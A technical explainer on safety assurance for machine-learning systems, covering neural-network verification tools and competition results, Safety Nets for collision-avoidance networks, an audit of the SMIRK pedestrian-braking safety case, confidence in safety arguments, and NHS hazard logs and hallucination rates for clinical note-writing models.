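Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, called ReLUs, that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. A ReLU is either inactive, with output 0, or active, with output z. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which standard algorithms can solve. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex solver avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to differ from max(0, z) and then repairing the mismatch. It considers a ReLU's two states separately only after five repairs to that ReLU.

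Most leading tools today calculate bounds instead. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons with outputs a and b, and the final output y = a + b. The requirement is that y never exceed 1.5.

| Range of x | a = max(0, x) | b = max(0, −x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

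The bound in the top row is too loose to prove the requirement because it ignores that a and b can't both be 1. Splitting the range in two brings the bound below 1.5 on both halves. This procedure is called branch and bound. Loose bounds never lead the tool to prove a requirement that the model violates, but they can make it split so often that it runs out of time and returns "unknown".

### Limits of scale in 2026

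*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of 13 tools on the same problems. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on four sets of problems.

| Problems | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
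| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Tools for verifying the ACAS Xu networks have improved considerably. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check one of the properties and did not finish on four networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

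The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

Networks can be trained to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. One such classifier gets 83.5% of its test images right, but α,β-CROWN can prove the answer correct for only 66% of the images when every pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps gets 57% right, and the answer can be proved correct under those changes for 35%. The competition's problems from such networks were chosen to favour hard ones, and the winner solved 38 of 60.

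An assessor also has to trust the verification tool. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence of confidence in development tools, which should include the verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check, so that an assessor would need to trust only that program.

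### Checking every entry of a table

If a complete specification exists and is finite, engineers can check all of it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Each has a lookup table with the best advice at every point of a grid, and this table is the specification. A "Safety Net" combines a network with a list of corrections:

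1. The developers train the networks on every grid point. They keep no test data apart, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. They run each trained network on every grid point and compare its advice with the table.
3. They store each point where the two disagree, together with the correct advice.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured values to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list of corrections, it uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network's.

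| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | about 860-fold | about 18-fold |

Agreement of 97.77% would be unacceptable for collision avoidance on its own, but here every error has a correction. A less accurate network makes the list of corrections longer, but the corrected advice on the grid is just as reliable.

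The reductions look larger than they are because the 4 GiB is the memory that a version of the real ACAS X would need, while the Safety Nets replace much smaller tables. A plain table storing the best advice for each grid point in a single byte would take 2.1 MiB for the turns and 35 MiB for the climbs and descents. Both tables are smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets, and neither needs a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain table. For the turns, the networks are larger than the plain table even without the list.

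Compression may well be worthwhile for the full system, whose tables are far bigger. The simplified version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu allows speeds up to 600 knots. A comparable grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792. Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net for that system to be considerably larger than theirs, so the study is better evidence for the checking method than for the savings from compression.

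They also map the method to the objectives in EASA's guidance. The right-hand column adds what an assessor would still have to ask.

| EASA objective | How the full check addresses it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04: quantifiable limits on error for new inputs | No errors at any grid point | Values between grid points |
| LM-10: verification of the trained model against requirements | Comparison with every entry in the table | Whether the table's advice prevents collisions |
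| LM-12 and LM-13: stability and robustness | The grid includes the edges and corners of the domain | Inputs outside the domain, which another part of the system must catch |
| LM-16: confirmation that verification is complete | An exact count of the points checked | Whether the grid is fine enough |
| IMP-11: verification of the model as integrated in its component | The same comparison | Whether it ran on the software and hardware that will fly |

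This mapping is the researchers' own, and it refers to the guidance published in 2024. EASA's proposed new version splits LM-04 into an objective to meet before testing and one to meet afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the full check satisfies the later objective, but this leaves the earlier one unaddressed.

### Between the grid points

A network that gives the right answer at two neighbouring grid points can still give a wrong one between them. The Safety Net prevents this by rounding inputs to the nearest grid point. This guarantees that the aircraft gets the table's advice for that point, which may not be the best advice for its actual position.

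The original systems instead interpolate the table's scores between grid points. In this illustrative case, the higher score wins:

| Position | Clear of conflict | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Grid point A | 10 | 9 |
| Grid point B | 0 | 8 |
| 40% of the way from A to B, interpolated | 6 | 8.6 |

The interpolating system advises a left turn, while the Safety Net rounds to A and reports "clear of conflict". The grid for the turns has direction steps of 9°, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that is a sideways shift of about 3,100 feet. A finer grid reduces the difference but adds points to check and possibly corrections to store.

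Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues whose guarantee covered continuous regions, including the space between grid points. It divided a reduced version of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verification tool tried to prove that every answer the network could give there was consistent with the table, and boxes without a proof went into the list of corrections. However, the study covered only one pair of speeds and one value of the time until loss of vertical separation, and its networks were much larger, at 122 to 218 MB.

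### Why this does not carry over to camera images

The collision-avoidance networks have few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and a table of correct answers. A camera network has none of these. Even the runway network that shrinks each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels could receive about 10³⁰⁸ images, assuming 256 shades of grey. That is too many to check, and no table gives the correct answer for each.

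Proofs about images therefore usually start from a single photograph x and allow every pixel i to change by at most ε:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x′) = f(x)

This property is called local robustness. It can protect against sensor noise or an attacker's invisible changes. It doesn't require the original answer to be right, and neither does the requirement that a classifier keep its answer when frost is added.

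Safety requirements concern larger changes, such as fog or a branch in front of the sign, and widening ε to cover them doesn't help. Suppose a sign has dark areas of brightness 0.2 and light areas of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fog changes some pixels by 0.4. With ε = 0.4, the region includes the foggy sign, but it also includes a plain grey patch in which every pixel is 0.55. No network can be expected to recognise a stop sign in that patch, so the proof must fail even if the network recognises signs well in fog.

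### Describing fog instead of pixels

The alternative is to describe the change itself. A simple formula for haze blends every pixel with the brightness c of the fog:

x′ᵢ = (1 − h) · xᵢ + h · c

The haze level h is now the only variable. The property becomes "for every h from 0 to 0.5, the network still recognises the sign", and the region no longer includes the grey patch. Because the formula is linear in h, a tool can treat the formula as an extra layer in front of the network.

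*DeepCert* (2021) presents a method of this kind from the University of York. Engineers encode haze, blur or a change of contrast, then check the network's response with both tests and formal verification. The method also generates counterexamples, which are images that the network gets wrong. The paper demonstrates the method on German traffic signs and a standard set of small photographs, and recommends using the results to choose a network that suits the expected conditions. In the BSI stop-sign case, such a proof could rule out failures between the haze levels that the testers tried.

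The proof holds only for fog as the formula describes it. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while the simple formula treats every pixel alike, so engineers need photographs of real fog to check the model. Each proof also covers only one photograph. If the proof succeeds for 1,000 randomly chosen stop signs, the zero-failure formula for test results gives an upper bound of 0.3%, at 95% confidence, on the share of all signs for which it would fail. A proof is stronger evidence about each sign than a single passed test, but engineers still need statistics to generalise from the sample to signs on the road.

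Several problem sets in the verification competition replace the formula with a second network that generates images. In one set, the generator draws a taxiway as seen from an aircraft, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then analyse the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. Ladner and colleagues list nine tools that solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and disproving one. In another set, a generator draws a car at a given distance and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The best tools disproved 12 of the 21 properties and proved only eight. In both sets, a proof covers every image the generator can draw but no others, so it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway if the generator never learned to draw one.

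Such proofs can fall far short of practical requirements for camera movement. One set of problems concerns a camera that moves or turns slightly while pointed at an object indoors. The best tools proved 93 of the set's 100 properties, but the example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the shaking of a car's camera. The problems are difficult partly because they give each pixel its own upper and lower limit, so the region again includes combinations of pixel values that no camera movement would produce.

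Better specification languages remove some of the practical obstacles. Earlier versions of VNN-LIB, the format in which the competition states its properties, could not express trigonometric functions or relations between two networks, so teams sometimes had to build parts of the specification into the network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and multiple networks. An engineer could now write a haze formula into the property, or require two versions of a network to agree. The language still has no built-in definition of terms such as "fog" or "pedestrian". Somebody has to define them with a formula or another network, and if that network also learned from examples, it has the same grounding problem.

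### Rounding and deployed code

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two computers running the same network can therefore give different answers when two scores are almost equal.

Rounding also affects the solver. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct result. The 2026 competition had a related problem with counterexamples close to the limit, so its organisers now rerun each one in a fixed software version. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but its answer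 can't be used to reject another tool's proof. Using a fixed version makes the scoring repeatable, although the software in a vehicle may round differently.

Engineers can allow for such differences by proving a property with a margin. If each score on the aircraft's computer differs from its exact value by at most d, the order of two scores cannot change if the proof shows a gap of more than 2d. Engineers have to derive d for the actual hardware and software, because the largest difference seen in a test may not be the largest possible. If they convert the weights to a less precise format to save memory, the deployed network is a different function and needs its own proof or a larger margin.

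For a Safety Net, the simplest remedy is to repeat the full check on the flight computer. Otherwise, the developers' workstation and the aircraft's computer could resolve a near-tie differently, and the list would contain no correction for it. Christensen and colleagues measured an average of 46 microseconds per answer for climbs and descents on a workstation's processor, so checking all 36.5 million points would take about 28 minutes. On a computer a hundred times slower, it would take about two days.

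## Assembling the documents into a safety argument

A proof or a passed test supports a claim about a car only if somebody explains which requirement it addresses, under what conditions it holds and why it is enough. Engineers give this explanation in the safety case, often as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the notation's elements. The examples in the table come from SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator.

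| Element | What it contains | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is true or false | The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim holds | Rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | The hazard analysis found the right requirements |
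| Strategy | How the claim splits into smaller ones | Argue separately about development and deployment |
| Justification | Why a choice is reasonable | The project's partners reviewed the requirements in workshops |
| Evidence | A document that supports a claim directly | Results on the verification data |

Engineers split each claim into smaller ones until a document can support each. The argument can fail even if every document is correct, because the smaller claims may not be enough to prove the larger one. Suppose a team shows that a network finds 99% of pedestrians and produces its output within 50 milliseconds. The car could still fail to stop in time if the camera's range is too short. Some frameworks therefore add "side claims" that justify a step in the argument, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains.

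### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, provides a template for a safety argument at each of six stages. The original version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, defines 34 documents. Five are inputs, such as the system description, and six are the templates. The stages produce the other 23.

| Stage | Question | Documents produced |
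|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the component do in this system? | Safety requirements allocated to the component; argument |
| 2. Requirements | Which measurable requirements on the model follow? | ML safety requirements; results of their validation; argument |
| 3. Data | Are the data good enough to build and test such a model? | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; log of how the team generated them; validation results; argument |
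| 4. Learning | Did the developers build the model sensibly, and does it pass their tests? | Model; development log; internal test results; argument |
| 5. Verification | Does the model pass independent tests or proofs? | Verification results; verification log; argument |
| 6. Deployment | Does the component still meet its requirements inside the system? | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; argument |

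Developers train on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. A separate team collects the verification data to try to make the model fail. The stages repeat. For example, if the model often fails in bright sunlight in the internal tests, the developers go back to stage 3 and collect more sunny images.

The log of erroneous behaviour lists the wrong outputs that the model is expected to produce and the rest of the system must tolerate, such as a short gap in detection that a tracker can bridge. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues replace this log with a list of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor and the software library, and increase the total to 36 documents. A team that follows the newer version needs to record known errors elsewhere, such as in the list of "known insufficiencies" that ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

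Paterson and colleagues report that teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment and one that raises wildfire alerts. They also list questions the method leaves open, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

### SMIRK from hazard to log

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the code, the data and all 34 documents for SMIRK. They work at a Swedish research institute, a university and four engineering companies, and none of them had helped to write AMLAS. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The system decides in five steps whether to brake:

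1. A radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, the process continues. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in that time.
2. A network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. An anomaly detector checks whether the pedestrian in the image resembles the training data. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Unfamiliar pictures usually come out worse, so the detector rejects those with a reconstruction error above 0.004.
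4. A set of rules rejects the impossible, such as flying pedestrians.
5. If the pedestrian passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian. The severity is very high, but the driver can still brake. In the second, called ghost braking, the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The detector mainly addresses the first hazard, and the anomaly detector mainly addresses the second.

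The simulator provides eight human figures and five geometric shapes. Each figure walks or runs through the same 616 scenarios, which vary its speed, angle and distance, and each shape crosses the road in 20. The team split the data by figure:

| Dataset | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
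| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a harder test than the usual random split, because the network has never seen the people in the test images. A company that had no part in developing the model ran the verification. The next table gives the results for the four main performance requirements, for the detector alone and with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test: alone | Internal test: with anomaly detector | Verification: alone | Verification: with anomaly detector |
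|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of 5 images with 2 or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component easily met two further requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm against a limit of 50 cm, and the component processed images at least 19 times a second against a required minimum of 10.

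The detector alone failed the false-positive requirement in both tests. The developers had set its confidence threshold to give 0.1% false positives on their validation images, in which the only shape was a cylinder. In the internal test, the detector mistook cones and spheres for people. The anomaly detector rejected every shape in both tests. The 13 remaining false positives in the internal test were real pedestrians with badly placed boxes around them, so braking would have been the right response.

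Finally, the team ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. The car hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which left about a second to brake. Both scenarios count as passes because the test required only that the car brake.

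The log of erroneous behaviour has three main entries. The detector does worse on "occluded" pedestrians and on distant children, and the anomaly detector is unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 m. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

### Auditing the thresholds

The first thing to check is the source of the 93%, which Borg and colleagues took from an example in AMLAS. The example requires a component to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". AMLAS cites Gauerhof and colleagues for it but gives no derivation, and says its examples are only for clarification. Another of its examples uses 80% for pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues also say they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Those tests can show that SMIRK reaches 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough.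 To show that, the team would need a tolerable rate of missed pedestrians, which the hazard analysis does not give, and a calculation like Pai's for the No Entry sign.

The team also used an odd measure, dividing the correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. In the internal test, 101,493 of the 105,588 images within 80 m show a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score 96.1%. If one image in ten had shown no pedestrian, a perfect detector would have scored 90% and failed.

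Dividing by all images has the opposite effect on false positives. The detector alone produced 444 false positives, over 420 of them on shapes. Only 4,095 images within 80 m had no pedestrian, so it falsely detected a pedestrian in about one in ten of them. The rate over all images is only 0.42% because the rest of the test set contains pedestrians. With five times as many pedestrian images, the same detector would have met the 0.1% limit. An assessor should ask for the rate among images without a pedestrian, since ghost braking can happen only in those images.

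The anomaly detector's perfect record on shapes is also weaker evidence than the number of images suggests, because the two tests include only 80 crossings by a shape. If each crossing counts as one trial, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids, and none of the tests included a deer or a rubbish bin. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data limit the value of such negative examples.

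### The pedestrians at the edge of the picture

In the internal test, the detector's recall was 0.9986 over all distances but 0.78 for the "occluded" slice. This slice held only 778 of the 139,526 images (0.6%) but 169 of the 191 misses. Without it, recall would have been 0.9998. The team had chosen its slices in advance, so it didn't need slice discovery to find the weakness.

The name of the slice is misleading. The team counted a pedestrian as occluded if the box around them touched the edge of the image, so these pedestrians were entering or leaving the camera's view, not standing behind a van or a tree. An engineer who read only the log would probably plan tests with parked cars and learn nothing about this failure.

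Whether the failure is dangerous depends on speed. If a car and a pedestrian are on a collision course and neither changes speed or direction, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the camera until the impact. For a pedestrian who crosses at a right angle,

tan(angle) = pedestrian's speed / car's speed

The camera covers 22.5° to each side, and tan 22.5° is 0.41, so a person running at 4 m/s stays at the edge of the picture, or outside it, whenever the car drives below about 35 km/h. At 70 km/h the same person appears well inside the picture. The log should include this limitation so that the engineers of the surrounding system can add a wider camera or a second sensor for low speeds.

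The slice's miss rate is 22%, but the limit for pedestrians within 50 m is 7%. One robustness requirement is that the component perform as required in every situation in its operational design domain, and on a plain reading this slice violates it. Borg and colleagues note the exception, call it expected and still count the robustness requirements as met. An assessor shouldn't accept that without a separate limit for pedestrians at the edge and an argument that the limit is safe.

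### One percent or three

The sequence requirement also has two versions. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences of five images must have no more than one miss, so 1% may fail, but the limit in the results table is 3%. The component meets both limits in the internal test, where 0.24% of sequences failed. On the verification data, 2.3% failed with the anomaly detector switched on, which is within the table's limit but exceeds the one in the written requirement.

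This changes the verdict on the whole component, because neither version meets both requirements on the verification data. The detector alone meets the sequence requirement but produces too many false positives. Adding the anomaly detector brings false positives within the limit but makes the component fail the sequence requirement as written. The 3% may be a slip or a deliberate revision, but Borg and colleagues give no reason for it, and an assessor has to apply the approved requirement.

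### The road worker

The anomaly detector also causes the failed sequences. On the verification data, it raises the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 203 are images of the child, 13 of the businesswoman and 2,546 of the road worker. The road worker probably doesn't look enough like any of the three people in the development data, so the detector, which is meant to prevent ghost braking, flags him as an anomaly and the car doesn't brake.

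The published counts allow an estimate of how often this happens. The two adults share about 58,000 images within 50 m, or roughly 29,000 each, and at least 2,591 of the road worker's are misses. He is therefore missed in about 9% of his images, compared with less than 0.2% for the detector alone. This exceeds the 7% limit, and the component is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

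Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 m. These findings apply to the detector alone. When the component includes the anomaly detector, the road worker is the worst case but is missing from the log of erroneous behaviour.

A rejection is also worse than an ordinary miss. After a miss, the detector can still succeed on the next image, a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's rule for rejections is "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so one mistaken rejection disables the brake for the rest of the encounter. The road worker appears in four of the 25 system scenarios, and the car braked in all four. By the zero-failure formula, four passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

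The data checks couldn't have caught the problem. The team compared the ages and sexes of all eight of its figures with those of pedestrians killed in Sweden and found similar proportions, but the network learned from only three figures, all adults. AMLAS calls for balanced data for the model to learn from, so the relevant balance is that of the development set.

### What an assessor should conclude

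Some of the system test results also don't match the test plan. In about half of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car's initial speed is outside the planned range. One scenario planned for 15 to 20 m/s ran at 3.7 m/s. In two others, the pedestrian should have started less than 25 m away, but the smallest recorded distance is over 30 m. The team may have mixed up some rows, or the simulator may have run different scenarios from those planned. The claim that the tests cover every pair of conditions is unsupported until somebody resolves the mismatch.

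An assessor should therefore reject the claim that the component meets all its requirements, even in the simulator. The team would have to derive the permitted miss rate from the hazard, decide between 1% and 3%, and change the anomaly detector so that it accepts road workers. The team would then need new verification data, because the developers now know which figure caused the problem.

The case gives good support to the narrower claim that, in the simulator, the detector alone finds over 99.8% of pedestrians within 80 m, in images of three people who were not in its training data. It provides almost no evidence about performance on a real road. The car was even stationary while the team recorded the images.

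Completing all 34 documents did not prevent these errors. The log, the requirements and the results each look reasonable on their own, and the contradictions appear only when a reader compares them. The project deserves credit for its openness, since few manufacturers publish enough for an outsider to make this comparison.

### Recording doubts

An argument written only to support its conclusion tends to leave out such problems. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting one is a reason to doubt it without showing the opposite. The SMIRK audit yields both:

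| Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The component misses the road worker in about 9% of images within 50 m | Rebutting | Sustained |
| 2.3% of sequences fail, against a limit of 1% | Rebutting | Sustained, unless the team can justify 3% |
| Nobody derived the 93% from a hazard | Undercutting | Open |
| The negative examples are all simple shapes | Undercutting | Tolerable in the simulator, but not on a road |
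| The 13 false positives left in the internal test are ghosts | Rebutting | Refuted, because they all show pedestrians |

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that engineers record each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) and its treatment in the safety case itself. Most engineers now deal with such doubts informally. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises the framework's three perspectives. In the positive perspective, the analyst builds a sound argument. In the negative perspective, the analyst looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the doubts that remain, which somebody must explicitly accept before the case is complete.

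According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the framework to general-purpose models, an unresolved doubt, or defeater, removes support from the claim it concerns and from every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. For SMIRK, the road worker alone would block the top claim. This rule is strict, but the team could exclude road workers from the operational design domain or accept the risk in writing, and an assessor could then judge that decision.

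### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers disagree about whether they can express confidence in a whole argument as a number. The simplest proposal is to count the defeaters the team has resolved, so a "Baconian probability" of 1|5 means one of five. This isn't a fraction, and nothing defines how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If the SMIRK team added five trivial defeaters, such as whether the images have the right size, and resolved them all, the score would rise to 6|10 even though the system still didn't brake for road workers. *Assurance 2.0* relates confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number, which is more sensible but requires somebody to judge severity.

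Others attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. This works well for failure rates, where the zero-failure formula links confidence to the number of passed tests. No such formula exists for a claim like "The data requirements are sufficient", so a figure of 95% would only be an expert's opinion.

Combining the figures adds another difficulty. Suppose an argument needs six claims to be true, and experts have 95% confidence in each.

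| Assumption about the doubts | Confidence that all six claims are true |
|---|---|
| All six claims are true or false together | 95% |
| The doubts are independent | 74% |
| At most one claim can be false at a time | 70% |

The same six opinions can give an overall confidence of anything from 70% to 95%, depending on how closely the doubts are related. In SMIRK the doubts are certainly related, because most of the evidence comes from one simulator, but nobody knows how closely.

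*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network to represent such relations. Its example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. The network combines the quality of the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of the tests with current conditions such as fog and light. While the car drives, the network estimates how likely the object detector is to behave correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. This is more useful than one fixed figure for the whole safety case, because confidence in the detector should fall when fog comes in.

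The result still depends on the quality of its inputs, and some published inputs look doubtful. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits of the operational design domain with rules that an algorithm learns from simulations. At 60 km/h in dry weather, one rule can put the car inside the domain while another puts it outside. In heavy rain, a third rule excludes the car when visibility is better. An engineer can find such mistakes by reading the rules, but not from the final percentage.

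*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and predicts that engineers will often settle for a verbal judgement such as "adequate". For now, a verbal judgement is the better practice for the argument as a whole. The argument should still give failure rates and their confidence limits next to the claims they support, and list the doubts with the name of the person who accepted each one. If a team also reports an overall percentage, an assessor can use it to decide which claims to examine first, but a high percentage shouldn't outweigh a sustained defeater.

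## Language models and open-ended functions

Testers can check SMIRK's decisions because the simulator records where each pedestrian was. No such record exists for a language model that turns a doctor's consultation into a written note. Two doctors who heard the same conversation would write different notes, and both could be good. A summary also has to leave things out, so an omission may be an error or what the reader wanted.

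The inputs are just as hard to specify. Engineers can divide the weather into levels of rain and fog, but patients may mention anything, in any order and any accent. The severity of a mistake also depends on who reads it. A doctor who has just seen the patient may notice a wrong dose in the note, but a patient who reads the same dose in a letter may take it. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, likewise separates the risk to a cognitively impaired patient from the risk to a health-literate adult. Only two of the 11 studies counted invented content. One found none in answers to 60 caregivers' questions, which by the zero-failure formula is compatible with invention in up to 4.9% of answers.

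Users of a general-purpose model also choose the task. Medicine is an easier place to start, because the maker of a note-writing product fixes the task in advance and the English health service already expects a hazard log for the product.

### Clinical hazard logs in England

Two standards cover health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and care homes that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must run a risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The organisation that deploys the product writes its own hazard log and safety case. This division suits language models because the manufacturer knows how the product fails and the hospital knows who will read the notes.

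The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address AI. Health bodies only have to "have regard to" them, but changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* records that the public consultation on revising both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All 11 focus groups that met before the consultation named AI governance among the gaps, and none wanted to make the standards voluntary.

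NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025; third version July 2026) covers products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The second version lists hazards such as missing critical information, delayed output and wrong context, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. NHS England also warns that these products can acquire unintended functions. A doctor who types a free-text instruction may get a suggested diagnosis from a product that its maker registered only for summaries. The hazard log therefore needs an entry for the product going beyond its intended function, a hazard that a stop-sign detector does not have. The suggested controls include restrictive output formats and user training.

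*Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a company that trains clinical safety officers, reports that people interpret the "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" columns of the NHS hazard log template very differently. For a note-writing product, the rating could depend on whether the doctor's proofreading counts as an existing control. The initial risk may look low if it does, but the product may look unacceptable if it doesn't. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for these products during 2026 and 2027.

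### Counting errors in 450 clinical notes

Whoever fills in such a log has to decide what counts as an error. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians did this for notes written mostly by GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops such a product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mainly using public transcripts of mock primary care visits, and changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments.

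They recruited 50 doctors, and two of them reviewed each note in both directions:

1. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript. If the transcript didn't support it, they labelled it a hallucination.
2. They checked every sentence of the transcript against the note. If it was clinically relevant and missing, they labelled it an omission.
3. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise as minor.
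4. Where the two disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience decided.

This procedure doesn't need a single correct note. It needs only a judgement on each sentence, although "clinically relevant" still leaves room for disagreement.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
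| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last row matters most to a surgery. The hallucination rate was only 1.47%, but notes averaged 29 sentences, and there was about one major hallucination for every five notes. The 3.45% omission rate understates the share of relevant sentences that went missing, because its denominator includes greetings and small talk, which the note should leave out.

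Both percentages pool results from several experiments, so neither is the rate for a product that anybody would use. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. Another started from deliberately bad notes, and in a third, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. An engineer needs the rate for the configuration that will go into service.

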